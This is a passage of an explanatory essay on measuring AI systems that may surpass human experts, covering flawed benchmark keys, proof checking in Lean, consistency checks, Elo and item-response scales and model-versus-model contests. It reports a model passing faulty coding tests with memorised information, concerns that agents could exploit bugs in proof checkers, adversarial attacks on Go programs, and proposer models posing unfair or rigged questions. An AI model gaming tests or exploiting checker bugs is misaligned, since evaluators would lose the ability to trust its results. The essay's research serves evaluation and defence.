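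The remaining failures suggest what a harder test might measure. In all four attempts at one question, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128 but then added their reciprocals, when the question asked for the sum of the numbers themselves. High scores on closed questions also don't show that a model can do the work of a physicist. Ansari and colleagues set GPT-based agents to work on several open problems in theoretical physics and had not fully solved any.

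### Unpublished problems in theoretical physics

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) avoided several of these faults by collecting 50 unpublished problems from specialists. A leading expert could typically solve one in a day or less, while a physicist from a neighbouring field would need much longer. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it, for example from five dimensions to four. They could reuse their own code, but anyone else would have to find the paper, reconstruct the method and adapt it. The team asked for numerical answers that nobody could guess, so the grader didn't have to compare formulas. They also kept problems that models could solve, which avoided the selection effect described above.

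GPT-6 Astra, with web search and other tools, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of less than $3. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Without web search, both solved 46.

Astra's score was lower at first because the original answer key contained errors. When Chandra and colleagues took Astra's apparent mistakes back to the experts who had contributed the solutions, the experts found subtle errors in several of their own solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution each time.

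The one problem Astra failed was to find an equation that produces a given curve. No other model solved it, and Chandra and colleagues say its solution depends partly on a play on the terms in the question. Two other questions did not specify a convention, so the team accepted each of the models' choices. With only 50 problems and a single run, 49 correct answers are compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to almost 100%. The benchmark is therefore of little use for measuring how much better a future system is.

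Some contributors used AI to help them solve their problems. If a model had led an expert into a mistake that Astra also made, the answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to recheck them.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in January 2025 because models were scoring above 90% on older academic tests. According to Epoch AI, it has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, and nearly 1,000 experts contributed, competing for a prize pool of $500,000. The makers screened out questions that models could already answer. The original paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reported a best score of 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

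Doubts about the key arose long before that. FutureHouse, which builds AI for science, used human reviewers and AI to check the chemistry and biology questions against published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading. Experts had spent only a few minutes on each question when the exam was made, and the makers had not required a full accuracy check. A later project, HLE-Verified, repaired questions throughout the exam. OpenTrain, a platform for AI training data, reports that the repairs raised eight models' scores by 7 to 10 points on average.

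These faults make it hard to know what a good score is. If the key is wrong for 29% of the questions in a subject, a system that makes no mistakes will score 71%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had learned the key or made the same errors as the people who wrote it. Nobody has established what a system that makes no mistakes would score on the whole exam, so we can't tell how much of the 25.8% that Fable 5.2 missed is due to its own mistakes. The rise from 8% is still far too large for faulty keys to explain, because the keys were no better in 2025.

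The makers have since produced HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up version with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, runs it without tools and reported 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026. That figure isn't comparable with Fable 5.2's 74.2%, because the models, questions and conditions all differed.

### Programming tests that reject working code

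Programming benchmarks use automatic tests instead of an answer key. SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report and the program it refers to, then runs hidden tests on the model's repair. Some of the original tests rejected good repairs, so in 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500, which it named SWE-bench Verified.

By early 2026, improvement in the best scores on SWE-bench Verified had slowed at about 81%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). The most common fault was a test that required details missing from the bug report. In one task, a repair passed only if it included a function called "get_annotation", a name the model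 couldn't have known from the report. Other tests checked for features that weren't in the report.

If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score on the 500 would be 83.6%. The best models were already close to that. But GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned release notes for a later version of the software, which included the name of the parameter that the hidden tests required. Every leading model OpenAI examined could also reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory. Like system B, these models gained marks on faulty questions because they had information about what the key required.

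The best score on a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI had recommended it as a replacement, but the company's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of its tasks are broken too, and withdraws the recommendation. A system can still score 80% because some of the faulty tests are too lenient and accept incomplete repairs. Errors in an answer key can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, and you can't tell from the total which has happened.

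### Saturation across 60 benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common saturation is in 60 text benchmarks. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in their scores:

saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. On a test with 400 questions, scores of 90% and 88% give an index of 0.96, and scores of 90% and 80% give 0.45.

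Akhtar and colleagues count an index of at least 0.7 as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached it. That share depends on how they calculate uncertainty. They replace the number of questions with its square root to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, so a test with 400 questions counts as if it had 20. With the full 400, the index in the first example would be 0.44 instead of 0.96. When they recalculated with full question counts, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category, so "nearly half" is a loose estimate.

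Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, though the trend was weak, and larger ones tended to be less saturated. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private. Benchmarks that experts assembled were less saturated than others of similar age.

The index takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so the index can be high even if that score is far below 100%. Leading models may cluster at 80% because they have all reached their limit, or because the answer key is wrong on the other 20% of questions. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems, such as wrong answers or contamination, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks. Correcting a key can separate the models again. On CritPt, GPT-5.6 Sol led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 15 points before the physicists corrected the key and by 33 afterwards.

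### When experts cannot recognise the right answer

In all these cases, somebody could eventually see that the answer key was wrong. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, the risk researcher David Manheim considers fields where that may not happen. He imagines an AI system that detects a cancer on a scan where no doctor can see one. The doctors' judgement is the answer key, so the system's correct detection counts as a false alarm.

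Suppose doctors find cancer in 50 of 1,000 scans, and ten more patients have a cancer that no doctor can see. If the doctors' findings are the answer key, a system that flags all 60 patients appears to have made ten mistakes, while one that flags only the doctors' 50 gets a perfect score. A hospital comparing the scores might well buy the worse system.

If the ten patients fall ill a year later, their records will show that the system was right, provided that someone goes back and checks. Manheim doubts that anyone would. Treatment advice is harder to verify. If the system recommends a drug that doctors believe is dangerous for the patient, they won't prescribe it, and nobody will find out whether it would have worked.

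Manheim's argument doesn't give us a reason to trust a system that disagrees with doctors. A bad system also flags scans that look healthy, and doctors scoring a test can't distinguish it from a brilliant one. His argument applies less to fields with other ways to check an answer, such as chess, where programs can play one another, and mathematics, where a computer can check a proof.

### How far re-grading can go

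Experts can correct their answer keys, as the physicists did, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A physicist who made a mistake in a day-long calculation can recognise it in minutes after seeing the step where a model's solution differs. A corrected key can therefore be better than any the experts would have written without help.

In the example of 100 questions, reviewing system A's failures would uncover all 20 wrong keys, but reviewing B's ten failures would uncover only five, because B agreed with the experts' mistakes on the other 15. Auditors don't know in advance which system is like A, so they should examine the failures of several strong systems, along with a sample of the answers that everyone accepted. On four benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, so the 252 questions it passed went unchecked.

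The supply of experts is one limit on checking benchmarks. Fourteen CritPt problems went unreviewed for lack of time and expertise, and the three experts who approved each task in SWE-bench Verified missed faults that a larger group found later. AI can do some of this work. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks, while engineers who reviewed the same suspect tasks identified 249. But if the model checking the answer key makes the same mistake as the model taking the test, their answers will match and the mistake will go undetected.

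Even a perfect key would not prevent saturation. Experts can write harder questions and use the systems' own solutions to correct the key, but only while they can follow those solutions. A doctor who looks again at Manheim's scan has no faulty step to find. If the system's explanation is a faint pattern that nobody has connected with cancer, the doctor will probably mark the answer wrong again.

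## Checking answers that no expert can judge

People can check some answers that they could never have found. Someone looking for two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051, other than 1 and 8,051, might divide it by each prime number in turn and would succeed at the 23rd, 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication and doesn't require knowing how anyone found the numbers. When a task's answers can be checked this way, an examiner can grade a system that is better at the task than every expert. Manheim's doctor can't check the system's diagnosis on the day of the scan, but may be able to a year later if the patient falls ill.

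### How a computer checks a proof

The gap between finding and checking is widest in mathematics. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, quotes a definition of proof from the mathematician David Hilbert. A proof is a list of statements, and each of them is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, one of the form "A" and the other of the form "if A, then B". Here is a fragment:

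1. 12 is divisible by 4.
2. If 12 is divisible by 4, then 12 is even.
3. 12 is even.

A computer can check the last line just by comparing symbols. It confirms that line 2 has the form "if A, then B", that A matches line 1 and that B matches line 3. The check doesn't depend on the meaning of "even number". A full proof would also derive lines 1 and 2 from axioms, which is why formal proofs are so long.

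A proof assistant is a program that does this for real mathematics. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians. Its rules are more elaborate than Hilbert's, but a small component called the kernel still checks every step mechanically. Until recently, people had to write out all the steps by hand. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

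### How people checked the proofs of 2026

The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some trivial ones (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Levent Alpöge released the proof he had found with Claude as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A mathematician who read 20 pages a day would need 34 years to finish.

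The Lean and Mathlib communities checked the proof in about a day. They worked through four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). One was whether the code stated the hypothesis correctly, which was easy to settle because experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Dozens of people also compiled the code and got identical copies of the raw proof.

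One of the 17 million lines could still have changed the meaning of a definition, so volunteers put the hypothesis in a separate file that used only Mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved the statement in that file. Finally, several programs written by different people checked the raw proof, which Alpöge and Claude had needed months to find. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026) that one of these checkers took 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and another, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

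They used several checkers because a checker can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, including some in Lean's kernel. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner has not seen an agent do this without being asked. In response, Breitner wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement. That formal proof relies on ordinary set theory.

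Another result from that month shows why some abilities can't be measured without a proof. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as the cheapest cables joining a group of towns. In *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song gave a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists already had an equally fast method that relied on random choices, but the best method without them was slower by a factor that stays below 5 for any network anyone could build. Timing the programs would hardly reveal such an improvement, and no number of successful runs could show that the new method works on every network.

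In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes Khanna and colleagues, who say that GPT-6.2 Astra produced the main ideas and that the three of them had to "carefully verify" the argument before simplifying it. This kind of check depends on experts following every step and catching every mistake. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Buzzard notes on Xena that three of them have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.

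### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person has to confirm that the code states the intended theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Buzzard shows a two-line version in Lean that looks right but is false, because it allows zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This slip would do little harm, since Lean would reject any proof of a false statement. A slip that made the theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a valid proof of the easier theorem.

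Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary. An expert can usually compare a paper's theorem with the one in its code quickly, but not always. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry, and a reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions to understand the formal statement. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of those definitions.

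A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the written proof it was translated from is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system translating a written proof can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to its written proof. The theorem still holds, because one valid proof is enough, but an examiner could not use the Lean result to grade the written argument.

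A proof can pass a computer check even if no one understands it. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. The paper came with a Lean certificate, but Dana Moshkovitz, a specialist who had worked towards a proof for many years, could not read it without help from AI. The Economist's *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) describes many AI proofs as too big for people to digest. Such proofs can still be used to measure a system's ability, but mathematicians usually want an explanation as well as confirmation that the proof is correct.

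A checked proof earns a pass, not a position on a scale, so it is hard to tell from two proofs of different theorems which system is more capable. Some problems do allow degrees of success. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof, with Lean code, of a conjecture by Leslie Valiant. It concerns the permanent, a number that one calculates from an n × n table by adding and multiplying. Valiant conjectured that the number of steps this takes grows faster than any fixed power of n. Both companies proved it by showing that the calculation needs at least a certain number of steps:

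Anthropic: exp(c × (log n)^(4/3))

OpenAI: exp(c × (log n)^(5/4))

Here c is a positive constant that may differ between the two bounds. Anthropic's bound is higher for large enough tables, so it is the stronger result, and people can see this without judging the quality of the arguments. The best known method takes roughly 2ⁿ steps, far more than either bound, so future systems have plenty of room to prove higher bounds for the same problem.

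### Waiting for the outcome

Outside mathematics, an examiner can sometimes check an answer against a measurement. In CASP, a regular contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, the organisers choose proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, so that nobody can look up the answers. The organisers don't need to know how to predict the shapes themselves. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of the laboratory measurements. AlphaFold 2 is a specialised system, but the organisers could grade a language model in the same way. The check stops being useful when predictions become more accurate than the measurements, because the remaining differences may then be the laboratory's errors.

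Forecasts are harder to grade because luck affects each outcome. A common scoring rule is

score = (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Suppose each event in a long series really has a 70% chance of happening. A system that always forecasts 70% can expect an average score of 0.21, and experts who always forecast 60% can expect 0.22. The system is better, but it would take about 340 unrelated events for its expected lead to reach twice the standard error. Nobody could expect to beat 0.21 on these events. An examiner who doesn't know the true chances can't tell that the system has reached this limit.

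Medical advice is hard to check mainly because each patient's records show what happened after one treatment, not what would have happened after another. Clinical trials deal with this by assigning treatments at random and comparing the groups. A trial can show that a system's advice is better than doctors' on average, even if no doctor understands why. But Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, note that clinical trials take years. Newer models would probably have replaced the one tested by the time the results were in.

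### Looking for contradictions

An examiner who can't tell whether any single answer is right may still notice that two answers can't both be right. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for such contradictions in chess, forecasting and legal decisions. Mirroring a chess position doesn't change the players' chances, yet a chess engine gave opposite evaluations to two equivalent boards. A sporting record can only stay the same or improve, but GPT-4's forecasts of future records moved back and forth. An AI judge refused bail to a defendant, then granted it after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

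They could find such contradictions no matter how good a system was at the task. The systems are old now, but newer models contradict themselves too. In *Humanity's First Exam*, models often answered the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, and an examiner could have noticed the inconsistency without an answer key.

Contradictions also put a minimum on the number of errors. Suppose an examiner asks 1,000 pairs of questions whose answers have to agree, and a system contradicts itself on 80 pairs. At least one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 80 of the 2,000 answers (4%) are wrong. The true figure could be much higher, because two answers can agree and both be wrong.

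For that reason, a system that passes every check may still be useless. A chess engine that rates every position as equal will never contradict itself on mirrored boards. If a forecaster gives every event a 50% chance, its probabilities for an event and its opposite will always add up to 100%. Developers can also remove contradictions without making a system much better. They could have the chess engine evaluate a position and its mirror image and report the average, which would always pass the mirror test even if the average was badly wrong.

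A consistency check also depends on its rule. The rule about mirrored boards follows from the rules of chess, but the one about bail rests on a judgement that a longer criminal record should never help a defendant. Most people would agree with that judgement, but for harder legal questions, people might disagree about which answers are consistent.

### Specialists who can rule answers out

A heart specialist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a system's accuracy from many judgements of this kind.

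Each question has K possible answers, and each answer has its own specialist. The examiner picks one specialist at random and asks whether that specialist's answer is the correct one. If the reply is no, the examiner knows one wrong answer and checks whether the system chose it. A system that is right will never have chosen it. A system that is wrong has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong answers, and because the examiner picked the specialist at random, the chance that it is the one ruled out is 1/(K − 1). If A is the system's accuracy and q is the share of questions on which it avoids the ruled-out answer, then

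1 − q = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

which rearranges to

A = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With four possible answers, a system that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. At that accuracy, it would be wrong on 30% of the questions, and a third of those errors, or 10% of all questions, would fall on the ruled-out answer.

Ruling out one answer provides less information than giving the correct one, so the examiner needs n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) ruled-out answers to match the precision of n correct ones. This is nearly four times as many in the example above, but 71 times as many if there are 16 possible answers (K = 16) and the system is right only 20% of the time (A = 0.2).

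Yin and colleagues tested the method with small OpenAI models on benchmarks with answer keys, so they could compare the estimates with the usual scores. The table gives averages over three runs. The combined estimates also use a limited number of full answers.

| Benchmark | Score with the full key | Estimate from ruled-out answers | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 78.0% | 75.7% | 78.0% |
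| MedQA (medical exam) | 92.7% | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| GPQA (science) | 59.5% | 63.7% | 65.1% |
| MATH | 44.2% | 41.1% | 44.9% |
| MATH, with written reasoning | 83.9% | 81.4% | 83.9% |

The estimates were close, except on GPQA. An estimate from a small sample of full answers was also too high there, at 64.2%, so the error probably comes from the sample rather than the method. The results were much worse on a set of financial reports from companies in 16 industries. The model's accuracy was about 20%, and the estimates from ruled-out answers alone had a typical error of about 16 points.

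In these tests, Yin and colleagues generated the specialists' judgements from the answer keys, so every judgement was correct. Real specialists make mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. Suppose there are four possible diseases, and specialists miss the disease they treat in 30% of the patients who have it. If the examiner asks one specialist about each of 4,000 patients, about 1,000 patients will have the disease that their specialist treats, and the specialists will wrongly rule it out for 300 of them. They will correctly rule it out for the other 3,000. A perfect system would choose the ruled-out disease in 300 of these 3,300 cases, and the formula would put its accuracy at 73%.

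The method can measure a system that knows more than any one specialist, but not one that notices what all of them miss. If every specialist can recognise their own disease, the examiner could find the right answer by asking all of them, so the method mainly saves time. It also needs a fixed list of possible answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can be reduced to such a list. When a large piece of software fails, for example, the engineers responsible for each part can often rule out their own.

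### Open-ended work

Suppose a government asks an AI system whether to join a trade agreement. Nobody can prove that its advice is right. The government can't both join and stay out, so the outcome won't show what the other choice would have brought. The advice may be consistent and still be bad. Lawyers can rule out options that break existing treaties, but several will probably remain, and the best one depends partly on what the government values. Advice on a company's strategy has much the same problems.

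Research taste, the ability to choose problems worth working on, is similarly hard to check. A computer can check that a proof is correct but not that the theorem was worth proving. If other researchers ignore a new idea, they may never find out whether it leads anywhere.

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their own test of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents wrote. This fits METR's finding that models do worse on tasks that depend on judgement. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with checkable answers, so they may make automation look closer than it is. Kapoor and colleagues describe their results as early and plan to repeat the test as models improve.

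Reviewers can recognise a weak paper, so their judgement is good enough to measure agents at this level. It will become less reliable if agents' ideas surpass the reviewers' own, much as the doctors' judgement fails in Manheim's example.

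## Rating systems against one another

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, and within about ten years no grandmaster had a realistic chance against the leading programs. A grandmaster who disagrees with a top engine about a move is now usually wrong, so grandmasters can't reliably grade engines. But the rules of chess determine who wins, so programmers can measure engines without human judges by having them play one another, often for thousands of games.

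### Elo ratings

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system that most chess players use. It gives each player a number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. A win counts as 1, a draw as half and a loss as 0. If player A has the rating R_A and player B has R_B, A can expect to average

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. If A is rated 400 points above B, the exponent is −1 and A's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, which means about 91 points from 100 games.

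After each game, the system moves both ratings towards the result:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

K controls how fast ratings change. If K is 20, a player rated 400 points above an opponent gains 1.8 points for a win and drops 18.2 for a loss. Over many games, the ratings settle at levels where the predictions are right on average.

The formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 1,000 to everybody's rating would change no prediction. Ratings therefore rank players and measure the gaps between them, but they don't measure absolute skill. Ratings from two lists with no players in common can't be compared. The best chess engines are rated above 3,600 on engine lists, while Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2,882. The engines are certainly stronger, but they earn their ratings almost entirely against other engines, on a list whose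 starting level somebody chose. The difference of about 700 points is therefore a poor guide to how much stronger they are.

The great advantage of the system is that it can rate players stronger than any human. A new engine can be rated by playing any opponents that sometimes draw with it or beat it, including last year's engines. There may still be a ceiling, because most experts believe that perfect play in chess leads to a draw. Two nearly perfect engines would draw almost every game, and the formula would rate them as equals even if one was slightly better. Strong engines already draw so often from the normal starting position that tournament organisers start games from openings that favour one side and have each engine play both sides.

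### The Go programs that lost to bad players

Elo's formula assumes that strength is a single quantity, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found an exception in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They trained programs, which they called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The adversaries don't play Go well, but they won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings by tricking it into serious blunders. In the best-known version, the adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring before KataGo reacts to the danger.

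A score of 97% corresponds to a lead of about 600 Elo points. If KataGo is better than the best human players and an adversary is 600 points better than KataGo, the adversary should beat those players easily. But the adversary has very little skill, so no single set of ratings can fit all of these results.

The trick also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help and beat the programs consistently. The programs were therefore not reliably better than the best people, at least not against people who knew the trick. Their ratings did not reflect this weakness, because a rating summarises results against the opponents a system has met, and KataGo's usual opponents had not been looking for it.

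Training KataGo against the attack did not remove the weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences: training on hand-constructed positions, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different network architecture. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them, mostly with variations on the ring. Go is a narrow game with clear rules, the programs were far above human level, and the defenders knew what kind of attack to expect. General-purpose models face a much wider range of situations, so it would be surprising if they had no gaps of this kind.

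### Test questions as opponents

A test question can take the place of an opponent. In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published what is now the simplest model in item response theory:

chance of a correct answer = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This is Elo's curve in different units, with the question's difficulty in place of the opponent's rating. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one who is two units above it has an 88% chance. The statistician starts with a table of who answered which questions correctly and looks for the abilities and difficulties that make those results most likely, so nobody has to decide in advance which questions are hard.

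*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) sets out two assumptions behind the method. One underlying ability must determine most of the answers, and once that ability is known, a model's answer to one question must not help predict its answer to another. The second assumption is easy to violate. If ten questions are about the same picture, a model that misreads the picture may fail all ten, and the method will count one mistake ten times.

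Questions near the test-taker's level provide the most information. In Rasch's model, the information from a question is p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. That is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%, so a tester needs about 25 questions that the test-taker has a 99% chance of answering correctly to learn as much as from one with a 50% chance.

The method can also pick out odd results. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* points out that a test-taker who fails easy questions and passes much harder ones has a surprising pattern of answers, even if the total score is ordinary. This can help detect a model that proves theorems but miscounts coffee mugs, provided the difficulty ratings come from a group that finds counting mugs easy. If nearly every model in the data miscounts them, the method will rate the task as hard and won't flag the failure as odd.

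### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Individual benchmarks saturate quickly, and models released years apart have often taken none of the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a way to join many benchmarks into one scale, which Epoch AI uses for its Capabilities Index. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

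C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. When all the questions are about equally hard, the slope is steep, meaning that scores rise from near zero to near 100% over a small range of capability.

The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The method works despite these gaps because the benchmarks overlap. If one group of models took benchmarks X and Y and a later group took Y and Z, the results on Y connect X to Z, much as a shared opponent connects two chess players who have never met.

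As with Elo ratings, the zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction. The unit is arbitrary too, because doubling all the capabilities and difficulties and halving all the slopes gives the same predictions. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with IQ, ratios between scores are meaningless, but in theory a rise from 140 to 150 is as impressive as one from 100 to 110.

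Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 on its index, up from the previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. The five-point lead is substantial if that relationship still holds, but this is hard to check because METR's own measurements are uncertain at this level.

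The overall score hides differences between models. When Astra took the lead, Jaeho Lee gave these figures in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |

For programming, the model with the lower overall score was the better choice. (Astra's overall score later rose from 166 to 169, possibly because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as results come in.) Ho and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in older models. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, and Google's models did the reverse. Still, a single number predicted most scores fairly well. On benchmarks with results for more than 40 models, it accounted for an average of 81%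 of the variation. The same tendency produces a general factor among models.

The index uses each benchmark's average score, whereas ordinary item response theory uses the answers to individual questions, which developers often don't publish. As a result, how questions are grouped into benchmarks affects the outcome. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty would make its questions count twice as much, even if every model's answers stayed the same.

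### When no benchmark is hard enough

Suppose the hardest benchmark in the index has a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1 per point. The formula then predicts these scores:

| Model's index value | Predicted score |
|---|---|
| 160 | 50.0% |
| 180 | 88.1% |
| 200 | 98.2% |
| 220 | 99.8% |

Going from 160 to 180 points changes the score by 38 percentage points, while going from 200 to 220 changes it by less than two. On a benchmark of 500 questions, the smaller change is about eight answers, which chance or a few bad questions could easily cancel out.

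Errors in the answer key do more damage. If the key is wrong on 5% of the questions, a system that makes no mistakes will score 95%, and the formula will place it at about 189. Every better system will get the same value. If the key had no errors and a model scored 100% on every benchmark, the best-fitting capability would be infinite. Ho and colleagues' procedure includes a mild penalty on extreme values, which would keep the number finite, but its size would then depend on the penalty rather than the model's performance.

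Harder benchmarks solve the problem for a while, but at first they have the opposite problem. Nearly every model scores close to zero, so it's impossible to tell from the scores whether the benchmark is a little too hard or far too hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Someone also has to write the questions, which gets harder as models surpass the writers.

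### Models that examine one another

*Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the models write the questions themselves. The Princeton team wanted a contest that would work on any subject, without a human examiner or a judge.

The obvious design is a duel, in which two models set each other problems and score when the opponent fails. Two earlier projects, The Token Games and MathDuels, do this with logic puzzles and mathematics, where a program or an independent check can settle which answers are right. Other subjects need a judge, and a model in that role must be at least as able as the contestants and may favour models from its own family. Requiring the model that sets a problem to commit to an answer in advance doesn't solve this, because it can deliberately commit to a wrong one. It can also ask an unfair question, such as "What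 number am I thinking of?", or multiply two enormous prime numbers and ask the opponent to find them from the product. The model that chose the primes knows the answer, but the opponent could compute for centuries without finding it.

The post *how to measure intelligence beyond human scale* explains the team's solution, SepaRank. One model, the proposer, writes a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer. Each model on a panel of other models then reports a probability that the committed answer is "yes". The proposer's reward is the variance of those probabilities, so it is highest when the panel disagrees most. Some invented panels of five models illustrate this.

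| Kind of question | Probabilities of "yes" | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows the answer | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0 |
| Only the proposer can know | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Three solvers see the answer and two fall into a trap | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Only the best solver can work it out | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.04 |

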